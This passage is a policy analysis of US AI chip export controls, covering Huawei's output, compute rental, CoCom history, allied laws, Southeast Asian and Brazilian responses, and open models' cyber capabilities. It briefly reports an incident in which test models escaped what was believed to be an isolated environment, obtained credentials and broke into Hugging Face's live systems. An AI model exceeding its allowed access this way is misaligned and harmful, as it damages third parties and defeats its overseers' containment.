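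Company records could help separate the two explanations, because Chinese internet companies ordered from Huawei before 2022, during the ban and after the reopening. If a company cut its Huawei orders when it received H200s, American supply was displacing Chinese chips. If its Huawei orders kept rising at the same rate, displacement was unlikely. Budget papers showing Beijing's spending plans before each American decision would be even better evidence, but Beijing is unlikely to publish them.

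### Counting Chinese chips

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely, partly because they count different things. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Townhall says it shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 alone, and 572,000 in the first half of 2026, but gives no source.

Both could be right, because chips shipped in China weren't necessarily made there. CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC, deceived by front companies, had made more than two million dies for Huawei. Each 910C contains two dies, so that would be enough for about a million chips. Huawei also stockpiled imported memory before BIS restricted it in December 2024. Huawei's shipments therefore partly reflect past gaps in the controls and overstate what China can make by itself.

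Huawei's chips also vary in performance. The 910C has about 81 per cent of an H200's TPP. The newer 950PR, which Huawei designed for cheaper inference, has a TPP of about 8,000, roughly half that of an H200. If the 572,000 chips were a mixture of these two, they would equal between 290,000 and 460,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares them with China's other supplies.

| Supply | H100-equivalents | Which side it helps |
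|---|---|---|
| All China's computing in 2026 (Institute for Progress) | 4.6 million | Neither: this is the total, for comparison |
| Rented abroad | 1 million | Denial, because a ban can remove it |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | Denial, because Beijing won't accept the dependence |
| Huawei's shipments, first half of 2026 | 290,000 to 460,000 | Sellers, because shipments nearly doubled in a year |

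The chips in Hong Kong have more computing power than everything Huawei shipped in six months. Beijing has left them there, accepting a large shortage now to help its own industry.

Chinese chips are also weaker at training, where developers most need help. Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025) reports that companies wanted the H200 for training because domestic chips were more suitable for inference. Nvidia's lead over Huawei is much larger with its newest products. A GB300 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 60,000, nearly five times that of a 910C. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei can double its shipments and still fall further behind, which strengthens the case for refusing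 to sell. Sellers can reply that Huawei needs only to satisfy Chinese customers, who can't buy a GB300 anyway.

### Renting instead of selling

Christian Chung's proposal to lease computing power to Chinese customers looks like a compromise, because Chinese engineers would keep writing software for CUDA but Washington could still cut off access.

A Chinese developer running 100,000 H200s at 40 per cent of their peak could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 operations a year. If it owned the chips for five years, it would get about 6 × 10^27 operations. If it rented them and lost access after one year, it would get a fifth of that, which is still enough for 12 training runs at the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26. Renting is therefore a good compromise for limiting China's capacity over a decade but a poor one for holding back its next model.

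Renting has another advantage for supporters of managed dependence, because Beijing finds it harder to block than chip imports. Chinese companies rented large amounts of computing abroad in 2026, while their government let in only a small part of the H200s on offer. The November rule now limits these rentals to small amounts unless BIS grants a licence. Nvidia's licensed sales had also halted, so American policy at the start of December 2026 was much closer to denial than it had been in January.

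BIS could still use licences to run a leasing policy, approving named tenants for stated purposes and limited periods. Those periods would have to be short enough for inspectors to stop a training run they objected to. Such terms would give customers a strong reason to look for Chinese chips, so stricter leases are likely to create less dependence.

### What would count against each side

Denial would look mistaken if China quickly replaced what it lost. The Institute for Progress had expected rented computing to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Replacing that would take about 3.5 million chips as powerful as Huawei's 910C, which Huawei would need three years to ship at its early 2026 pace. If Huawei managed it much sooner, with dies and memory made in China, the controls would have delayed China only briefly. The case for denial would also be weaker if the rentals ended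 and the best Chinese models stayed only six months behind.

The case for selling would be weaker if Beijing kept blocking sales after Washington had reliably allowed them for several years, or if companies that received American chips bought as many Huawei chips as companies that did not. If Washington threatened to withdraw supply and China changed no policies in response, buyers' dependence would have produced sales but given Washington no influence.

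If controls mainly speed up substitution, Huawei's output should keep rising with demand. If output instead stalls once the TSMC dies and imported memory run out, while customers are still waiting for chips, then chipmaking machines and memory were the limit, and the extra demand from the chip ban did much less to speed up substitution than the ban's critics feared.

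## Agreement among supplying countries

The inputs to a typical chip can cross borders 70 times or more before the finished product reaches a customer, according to an Accenture estimate cited in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. Because no country has every stage of the supply chain, a government acting alone can't cut off every source of supply. The United States can stop Nvidia from selling to China, but if a foreign company makes a good enough substitute, its government may allow the sale. An American official told Reuters in October 2022 that the first AI chip controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

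### A supplier outside the agreement

Controls lose their effect faster when a supplier outside the agreement makes more and can expand faster. In a hypothetical example, a restricted party buys 100 units of computing power a year from three countries: 60 from the largest supplier, 30 from the middle one and 10 from the smallest. The two larger suppliers then agree to stop selling to it. The smallest stays out of the agreement, sells everything it makes to the restricted party and doubles its output each year.

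| Year | Units supplied if both larger countries refuse | Units supplied if only the largest refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

The joint refusal limits supply for four years and denies the restricted party 250 of the 400 units it wanted. If the middle supplier kept selling its 30 units a year, the shortage would last three years and total 140 units. Persuading that supplier to join therefore lengthens the shortage by one year and increases it by 110 units. If the restricted party's needs grow by 50 per cent a year, the smallest supplier cannot meet them until about the ninth year.

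Refusing to sell achieves less each year for the same lost sales. In year 1, the two larger suppliers give up 90 units of sales and leave the restricted party 90 units short. In year 4, they give up the same 90 units, but the party is only 20 units short. By then, the middle supplier may well question whether to keep leaving its old customers to a competitor.

The most doubtful assumption is that the smallest supplier's output doubles, because a chipmaker needs new machines to expand. If the larger suppliers also make those machines and withhold them, the smallest supplier stays at 10 units and the restricted party stays 90 short. How long an agreement on chips lasts may therefore depend on whether the same countries also agree to restrict chipmaking machines.

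### Three ways to bring others in

A government can negotiate shared rules with other suppliers, extend its own law to their companies, or use threats and rewards.

Shared rules take the longest to agree, but each government then enforces them with its own customs officers and courts. The main forum today is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of weapons and civilian goods with military uses. Every member must consent to a new item, and CSIS reports that adding one can take up to three years. Russia is a member, and the founding document rules out directing the arrangement against any state. Wassenaar is therefore of little use for controls aimed at China.

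The foreign direct product rule is faster than negotiating an agreement, because BIS can use it to restrict a Korean memory chip without waiting for the South Korean government to agree. But a government that never agreed to the restriction has less reason to help BIS find violations, and its companies have a reason to design out American parts. The rule also can't restrict a supplier that needs nothing American.

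Threats and rewards can persuade a government that sees no danger in the trade, but the country using them spends money or loses goodwill for as long as the controls last. BIS combined them with its legal reach abroad in December 2024, when it indicated that it might exempt South Korea from the foreign direct product rule if Seoul adopted equivalent controls.

An ally that joins may also need compensation for Chinese retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned in 2022 that following Washington would have consequences. In a related dispute in autumn 2025, the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers began to run short of basic chips. The Dutch government suspended its emergency order in November.

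### What CoCom achieved

All three methods appear in the history of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States and its allies used it from around 1950 until 1994 to keep military and industrial technology from the Soviet bloc and China. Japan and most NATO countries belonged. The members agreed on lists of controlled goods, and any of them could veto another's request to sell a listed item. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own law.

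Congress added a threat in 1951 with the Battle Act, which directed the president to end American aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Western Europe was still rebuilding and needed the aid, but presidents granted exceptions instead of cutting allies off. The threat lost most of its force as Europe recovered.

In June 1982, President Reagan used American export law to forbid foreign companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline if they were American subsidiaries or made the equipment under American licences. The British and French governments ordered companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban that November. BIS's foreign direct product rule has met less open defiance, probably because chip factories depend on a continuing supply of American machines, parts and repairs, whereas the pipeline's European suppliers already had much of the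 technology they needed.

CoCom's embargo probably delayed the Soviet computer industry. Around 1970, Soviet planners began to copy IBM's System/360 machines, which tied their industry to designs that were already several years old. The embargo's share of the lag is hard to estimate, because central planning also gave Soviet factories little reason to improve.

Enforcement was uneven. In the early 1980s, companies in two member countries, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, supplied the Soviet Union with milling machines and controllers that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The sales became public only in 1987, after the equipment had been in use for years.

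CoCom's members also disagreed about how much trade to give up. Britain dropped the stricter embargo on China in 1957 because it wanted the trade. During the détente of the 1970s, the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member, as Michael Mastanduno recounts in *Economic Containment* (1992). This made it harder for Washington to refuse the other members' requests. The Soviet collapse then removed the shared enemy, and the members disbanded CoCom in March 1994.

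A similar committee aimed at China would cost its members more. CoCom countries sold fairly little to the Soviet bloc, while ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue in 2026. However, the new committee would have the advantage of needing far fewer members, because few countries make advanced chips or the machines for them.

### What allied governments can control

CSIS surveyed allied export laws in March 2025. It found that governments could generally put advanced chips and chipmaking machines on a control list, even without international agreement. They had much weaker powers over particular buyers, services and goods made abroad.

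| | What it can control | Where its powers stop |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Goods on a common list, which members must license | Cannot make a member refuse a licence, and can block named buyers only through sanctions |
| Netherlands | Chipmaking machines, through its own national list | No list of restricted buyers, and no rules aimed at one country |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment, including 23 types added in 2023 | Its list of restricted buyers covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
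| South Korea | Listed goods, and transfers of important industrial technology | Narrower powers over buyers than the United States has |
| Taiwan | Listed goods, and work by its citizens and companies for China's chip industry | No real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule |

A member of the European Union can require export licenses for goods outside the common list on grounds of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power for its controls on chipmaking machines in 2023. The Dutch government therefore has more say over ASML's machines than the European Commission does. The Commission, as CSIS notes, doesn't process license applications or prosecute violators, and a member state could approve every application it received.

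Companies can get around a control that covers only exports by moving production abroad. In 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan began requiring individual licences to export three chipmaking chemicals there. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which didn't need a Japanese licence. With a rule like the foreign direct product rule, Japan could have covered those factories too.

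Services are another gap. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if every part involved is foreign. The Japanese and Dutch controls put no such limit on their citizens, so a Dutch engineer could lawfully do work in Shanghai that an American had to refuse. The allies' service controls also do too little to cover rented computing. A Japanese data centre that rents chips to a Chinese developer may need an American licence, but on CSIS's account of the law it would apparently need a Japanese one only if the work concerned weapons of mass destruction.

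Japan imposed its controls under a law passed in 1949, so weak legal powers do not fully explain why the allies moved slowly. Japan and the Netherlands announced controls on chipmaking machines in March 2023, five months after the United States, and began enforcing them in July and September respectively. Chinese companies stocked up in the meantime. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and most of these imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

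The allies have since filled some of the gaps that CSIS described:

- **Netherlands:** In April 2025, the government extended its controls to more measuring and testing equipment for chip factories.
- **Taiwan:** In June 2025, officials put Huawei and SMIC on their list of restricted buyers. CSIS had found no ally that publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies in this way.
- **European Union:** In September 2025, the Commission added advanced chips, quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment to the common list, including items on which Wassenaar had not reached agreement.
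- **Japan:** In October 2025, a wider control took effect on unlisted goods that could go into conventional weapons.

Taiwan's change is probably the most important for AI, because it covers the designer and the manufacturer of China's leading AI chips. None of these changes gives an ally its own version of the US foreign direct product rule. The allies still take months or years to follow US controls, which Washington can impose within days.

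### Pax Silica and the alignment bill

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition for the whole AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Its first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. In their declaration, the signatories promise to cooperate on investment, reducing excessive dependence and protecting sensitive technology.

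Unlike CoCom, Pax Silica has no common control list and gives its members no veto over one another's exports. Its declaration isn't binding and doesn't commit anyone to refuse a sale. The Netherlands and Taiwan attended the opening summit but didn't sign, although few governments matter more to the supply of chips. Eleven months after the launch, BIS added Singapore to its list of countries with a higher risk of diversion, even though Singapore was a member. The coalition may still help, because countries that can get minerals outside China have less to fear from Chinese retaliation.

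The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* describes a Senate proposal to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. The proposal is evidently the Match Act, which its sponsors want to pass as part of the annual defence bill.

Congress can't rewrite Dutch law, so it could compel the Netherlands only by pressuring Dutch companies or penalizing their government. Pressure could work on ASML, whose machines contain American parts. It would also stop Japanese and Dutch companies from selling and servicing equipment that their American competitors can't, a disparity the American toolmakers resent. But the Netherlands began restricting exports of extreme ultraviolet machines in 2019, after American officials reportedly showed its leaders secret intelligence, and it has extended its controls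 several times since. A law that treats the Netherlands as unwilling could reduce its cooperation on matters that American law doesn't cover, such as investigating smugglers in Dutch ports.

### The countries in between

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil host data centres that use advanced AI chips but don't make the chips. In November 2026, BIS began requiring a licence to export such chips to these countries, with an exemption for American-owned companies. According to Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026), BIS will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well its authorities cooperate. Licences may therefore be easier to get for exports to countries that police diversion.

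Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export control system, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau may also put foreigners who take part in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them. The rule's summary doesn't specify how much evasion a government must overlook to count as tolerating it.

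Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Data-centre and cloud projects made up 35 per cent of the investment the government approved in the first nine months of 2026 (RM123.5 billion of RM350.4 billion).

The effect on the wider economy looks much smaller. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites a worst case from the bank CIMB, in which data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of current construction is postponed. This would lower growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, compared with recent growth of about 5 per cent a year. Much of the money invested in a data centre pays for imported servers, which may be why such large projects add so little to national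 output.

These figures help to explain why Malaysia chose to comply. CIMB's worst case would cost the country somewhat less than $1 billion, while the United States bought about $52 billion of Malaysian goods in 2024, so even modest import restrictions could do more harm than losing some Chinese tenants. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply", and the government promised to tell data centres not to serve blacklisted companies. He pointed out that Western companies run most of Malaysia's largest cloud data centres. Those that are American-owned can still import chips without a licence.

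Malaysia may find it hard to keep that promise. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that the trade ministry did not yet have details of data centres' customers in China. Operators had never had to disclose this information, and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Landlords that provide only a building and power may not know who uses the computers inside. Malaysia's planned disclosure rules will cover only AI chips subject to American controls, so officials would learn nothing from them about data centres that run on Huawei chips. A broader data-centre bill is due in 2027, but it may come after the American deadline for existing rentals, which is 17 February.

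The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, also wants proof before accusing anyone. He told Malaysian media that he had received no evidence of illegal re-exports, and that investigators would need the shipping manifests before they could proceed. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), he will notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington communicates its requirements.

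Singapore has had similar trouble getting evidence. Its police began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was also interested, though the Commerce Department had opened its own case in 2024. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, says in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that the police then asked the American server maker Supermicro for information and received very little. BIS will have a stronger case for penalising governments that tolerate evasion if American companies and agencies have answered those governments' requests.

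Singapore's public response to the rule was cautious. Its ministries said in a joint statement, reported in The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*, that they did not condone companies using Singapore to evade other countries' laws and were exploring how local companies could keep "trusted access" to chips. About 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore, so its reputation for enforcing the law matters far more to it than the rent from a few data centres.

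Brazil complained more openly, though mainly about competition. According to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026), the software association ABES, which represents about 2,000 companies, objected that Brazilian cloud providers must wait for a licence while the Brazilian subsidiaries of Amazon, Microsoft and Google need none. The complaint is fair, since a Brazilian company with no Chinese customers can now lose business to an American one simply because its chips arrive later. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) adds that the rule may affect a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy and the data centres it wants to attract through the Redata programme.

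The Brazilian government set up a task force to measure the rule's effects and left open the option of negotiating or contesting it. But Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports that officials showed little alarm and recognised that the United States largely controls the supply. Indonesia and Thailand do not appear to have stated their positions as publicly. Both have less AI capacity to protect than Malaysia, though Chinese companies had been trying to put large numbers of chips in both countries too.

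### Do unpredictable controls drive allies away?

Chatham House argues that American unpredictability gives allies reason to be careful about relying on AI systems they don't control, and links this to the growth of sovereign AI. Sovereign AI refers to national programmes to build AI, or at least run it, under a country's own law. If Chatham House is right, each sudden control makes the next less effective, because more buyers will have found alternatives.

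The loss of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 gave allies a concrete reason to look for alternatives. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, and some companies had to stop work midway through a task. Their contingency plans covered failures that a supplier could repair, but Anthropic could not lift a government order. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

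Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo despite its alliance with Washington, while Russia revived its own system and China built another, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Galileo did not begin service until December 2016, and most phones that use it also use GPS, but Europe would now lose much less if the United States withdrew the GPS signal.

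The June order was probably not the original cause of the main sovereign AI programmes, because they predate it. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In October 2025, South Korea's government and several of its largest companies arranged to obtain more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. Governments also want such programmes for jobs, prestige and models that work well in their own languages. The June order may have strengthened the case for them, but showing this would require evidence that spending has since risen faster than already planned.

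South Korea is buying chips from Nvidia, and Europe's data centres will probably use mostly American chips as well. Buying chips protects these countries if an American company withdraws a model or a cloud service, but it makes them more dependent on American chips, at least until they can buy good ones elsewhere. The countries hit by the November rule also responded by asking for access to American chips. Two weeks is too short to tell whether any of them will switch suppliers, though, because a government planning to do so would be unlikely to announce it while its licence applications were pending.

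Most countries couldn't replace the leaders' models with their own. Training costs are growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, so a government that can just afford a frontier model today would need 8 to 43 times as much money to match the leaders three years from now. Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, was an easier task because a navigation signal that is good enough stays useful for decades. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only a handful of states can train models at the leaders' pace, though many can control how they run models and where they keep their data.

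A cheaper hedge against losing an American model is to keep an open model ready. The 35 H100s needed to hold Kimi K3 would cost about $1.2 million, including their share of the servers. A ministry could keep its most important services running on such a cluster, at lower quality. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing might restrict future Chinese models, for example if someone used one to attack Chinese interests. The ministry would keep the copy it had already downloaded, but that copy would gradually become outdated.

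They also recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access. Washington could, for instance, promise allied hospitals and power companies 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model, except in emergencies. The notice would give those users time to switch models, and the promise would barely constrain Washington unless it wanted to cut them off suddenly. Allies would still wonder whether a later administration would keep the promise, and would probably go on paying for some alternatives.

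## Actors who can do without the controller's supply

A ministry or hacking group that has Kimi K3's weights and its own servers to run them can keep working after Washington withdraws access to a closed American model.

An actor is independent of a controller if it can reach a given capability within a given period without anything the controller can withhold. The answer can change with the controller, the capability or the period. A Russian bank that uses Chinese models may be independent of Washington but not of Beijing. A Chinese company may have enough chips at home to serve its customers but too few to train a model as large as the leaders'. A country that can't make a certain chip this year may be able to make it by 2030.

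Independence also comes in degrees. Suppose a country needs 100,000 AI chips for a project. It has 20,000, and its factory makes another 20,000 a year. If the controller cuts off everything it can, the country will still have 100,000 chips after four years, so it is independent if the project can wait that long. If the project has to start in two years, the country will have only 60 per cent of the chips it needs.

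Now suppose the factory needs foreign spare parts, and without them its output halves every year. It makes 20,000 chips in the first year, 10,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. However long it runs, the total stays below 40,000, so the country never gets past 60,000 chips. The country seemed independent in chips only while it could get foreign parts to maintain its machines.

The table shows what a controller can still do about five kinds of actor.

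| Actor | What still works | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| A state with its own chips, clouds and models | Withholding machines, memory and the best chips | Until its own suppliers catch up, probably several years |
| An actor that already holds chips or weights | Withholding repairs, replacements and newer models | As long as the actor needs them, though it can go on using what it has |
| An actor whose aim needs little computing | Safeguards and monitoring on closed models | Until an open model can do the task |
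| A state with a second supplier | Withholding what the second supplier can't spare | Until that supplier has a surplus |
| The controller's own companies | Nothing in an export-control package | Never applies |

### How independent China is

China comes closest to having its own complete AI supply chain. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says the company is training the next generation of its Qwen model on chips it designed itself. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had already tried to train a model on Huawei chips, could not complete the run and went back to Nvidia. Success this time would show that Chinese developers can train strong models without American processors, though perhaps more slowly or with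 more chips.

The same report mentions that the latest American restrictions have slowed some Chinese models. If that is right, their developers did not have enough suitable chips at home to replace the ones they had been renting.

China's remaining needs are greatest in chipmaking machines and memory. World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理* reports that American restrictions prevent ASML from selling its newest lithography machines to China, which slows the country's progress from one chip generation to the next. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine early that year. The machine produced extreme ultraviolet light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took about thirteen years to go from prototypes to mass production,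 so even a project that moved twice as fast would reach mass production only around 2031.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main memory producer, could make about 2 million high-bandwidth memory stacks in 2026. Each Huawei 910C uses eight, so that would be enough for about 250,000 chips, even if SMIC could make more processors. Huawei has since announced memory of its own design, which could raise that limit if it can produce enough.

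Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China's chip industry "probably many years behind" in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending his government's policy, but the evidence on chipmaking machines and memory supports his assessment. China can already run its own models and train good ones on chips it holds, though it can't yet match the computing power of leading American AI companies. Controls on machines and memory should therefore remain somewhat effective into the 2030s, and the limit on cloud rentals works now, while Chinese chips are scarce. Refusing China access to closed American models achieves much less, because Chinese developers have their own models.

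### Chips and weights already in hand

A company that owns its chips loses them only slowly to faults. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from faulty memory in 54 days. At that rate, about 9 per cent of the chips would fail each year. An owner who could not repair or replace any of them would still have 62 per cent working after five years, and probably more, because a restart clears many such faults.

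Controls do more to stop this owner from expanding. It can't buy newer chips, so it falls behind developers who can. If the chips are in a friendly country, a location check might lead officials to them and a court might order their seizure, but neither is likely if the chips are in Shenzhen.

Model weights don't wear out. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under its own licence terms, but a licence deters only users whom Moonshot could sue. Users who host an open model themselves can also get around its safeguards, however well these resist trick prompts, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, CAISI also found that the safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks.

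A controller can still limit how many copies of a model such a user runs and withhold newer closed models. The value of withholding them depends on how soon someone publishes an equally good open model.

### Kimi K3 and the lag of open models

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI used two tests to measure this for cyberattacks in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results.

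The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far it can turn each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open model. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target machine. The best closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

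The second test was a 32-step attack on the simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers gave each model initial access to the network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, but a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent could plausibly produce that result, so the averages are more informative.

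The network had no active defenders, as The Decoder points out. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems when someone directs it to and gives it access. But no open model could do this a year earlier, and anyone with a modest cluster can now run Kimi K3.

Estimates of the lag vary with the task. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier overall (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Britain's AISI put the lag of open models on cyber tasks alone at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). AISI based this estimate on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and planned to repeat the tests on Kimi K3 once its weights were out.

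On other tasks the gap nearly vanished. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages, in rankings by the evaluator Arena. A model can evidently match the leaders at designing a page while remaining far behind them at breaking into a browser. In September, President Trump claimed that America leads "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half," which is a longer lead than either institute estimates.

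The AISI figures imply that an open model matches a closed model's new ability after roughly half a year. The safeguards and customer checks on closed models can protect against an attacker only during that time.

### Aims that need little computing

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a full attempt to attack a realistic simulated company network cost about £65 with the best public model. No public model completed the attack at that time. If an open model cost the same per attempt and succeeded once in ten attempts, each success would cost about £650 on average. A thousand attempts would cost about £65,000, which is less than the price of three H100s.

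Real attacks will probably cost more, because real companies notice intruders and the centre found that current models generate a lot of detectable activity. But even if an attack cost a hundred times as much, a chip control wouldn't stop the attacker.

Some military uses need even less computing. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone, which finds its own targets, carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin module on a Chinese-made board. The module costs hundreds of dollars and falls well below the thresholds for data-centre chips. Sanctions forbid its sale to Russia, but it fits in a coat pocket and is much easier to smuggle than a rack of GB300s.

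### A second supplier

Chinese models have spread furthest in countries that American companies refuse to serve. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had about 43 per cent of the chatbot market in Russia, 56 per cent in Belarus and 25 per cent in Iran. The Russian company T-Bank built its T-pro model on Qwen, Alibaba's open model. In March 2025 Iran presented a prototype of a national AI platform that used open-source software. Officials said the platform would keep working if the country lost its internet connection.

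Cloud computing from a rival provider is often not a second supply, because it can depend on the same controlled chips. Alibaba announced in September 2025 that it would open data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands, and add to those it had in countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. If it fills these with Nvidia chips, a customer in Dubai who chooses Alibaba over Amazon will still be subject to American control.

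China has exported few AI chips of its own. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered small numbers of an older Ascend chip to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, without closing a deal. In May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement within a day. BIS warned that same month that anyone using these chips might be breaking American law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. That warning matters much more to a Malaysian company that also buys from Nvidia than to a Russian company already under sanctions.

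Supply is probably the greater obstacle. Chinese developers would buy every good chip Huawei can make, so China would have to leave its own companies short to supply Russia or Iran. Russia and Iran can therefore get Chinese models easily but can't count on getting enough Chinese chips to train large models themselves. American chip controls will keep working against them until China has a surplus of chips.

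These countries also become dependent on Beijing. Anews reports that China has proposed export controls on AI tools trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking. If Beijing adopts them, foreign customers could lose access to future versions of these tools, just as Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5.

### The controller's own companies

In July 2026 OpenAI ran several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Export controls could not have prevented this, because OpenAI is an American company and was running its own models on chips it was entitled to use.

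The June order likewise left Anthropic free to run and improve its two restricted models. Chip controls, if anything, help American developers by leaving more chips for them to buy. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the Hugging Face incident on poor containment and object to reports that the models had "gone rogue". They think regulators pay too much attention to who may use a released model and too little to how its developer runs it before release.

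### Rivals who do not need each other

If the United States and China each had a complete supply chain, neither could restrain the other by withholding supplies. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Withholding something restrains an actor only if the actor needs it.
2. Two rivals with separate supply chains do not need each other's supplies.
3. So neither rival can restrain the other by withholding supplies.

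If a hegemon can withhold none of a target's inputs, Ω is 0, and so is the hegemon's leverage, log(1/(1 − Ω)). The target then loses nothing from a cut-off, so it will refuse any demand that would leave it worse off.

The first premise is true if it covers every kind of need. A government that can't withhold chips can still threaten tariffs or cut a bank off from dollars. The conclusion would hold in full only if neither rival needed anything the other could withhold, and America's need for Chinese rare earths shows they are far from that.

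The second premise is not true yet, though it could become true. China still needs foreign machines and memory, and American developers need Taiwanese factories that China could blockade. One side may also become self-sufficient before the other. If China completes its AI supply chain while the United States still buys Chinese rare earths, the United States will lose some of its leverage over China while China keeps its own.

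Defenders of supply controls can reply that independence is rarely complete, since an AI chip depends on hundreds of inputs and a controller needs to withhold only one that the other side can't replace. This argument is strong when applied to China's ability to build millions of advanced chips, but weak when applied to a group running Kimi K3, because a missing lithography machine doesn't affect a model that already works. The effect of a control therefore depends more on what the missing input is used for than on how many inputs are missing.

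They can also reply that even a temporary delay is useful. By the estimates given earlier, better methods let a restricted developer catch up with a fixed level of ability in a year or two. Open models now seem to take about half a year. That is enough time for a company to install an existing software patch, but a power company that has to replace the control systems in its plants needs years. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that frontier models may already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Delay therefore protects people only if somebody does the repairs in the meantime, which export controls don't fund.

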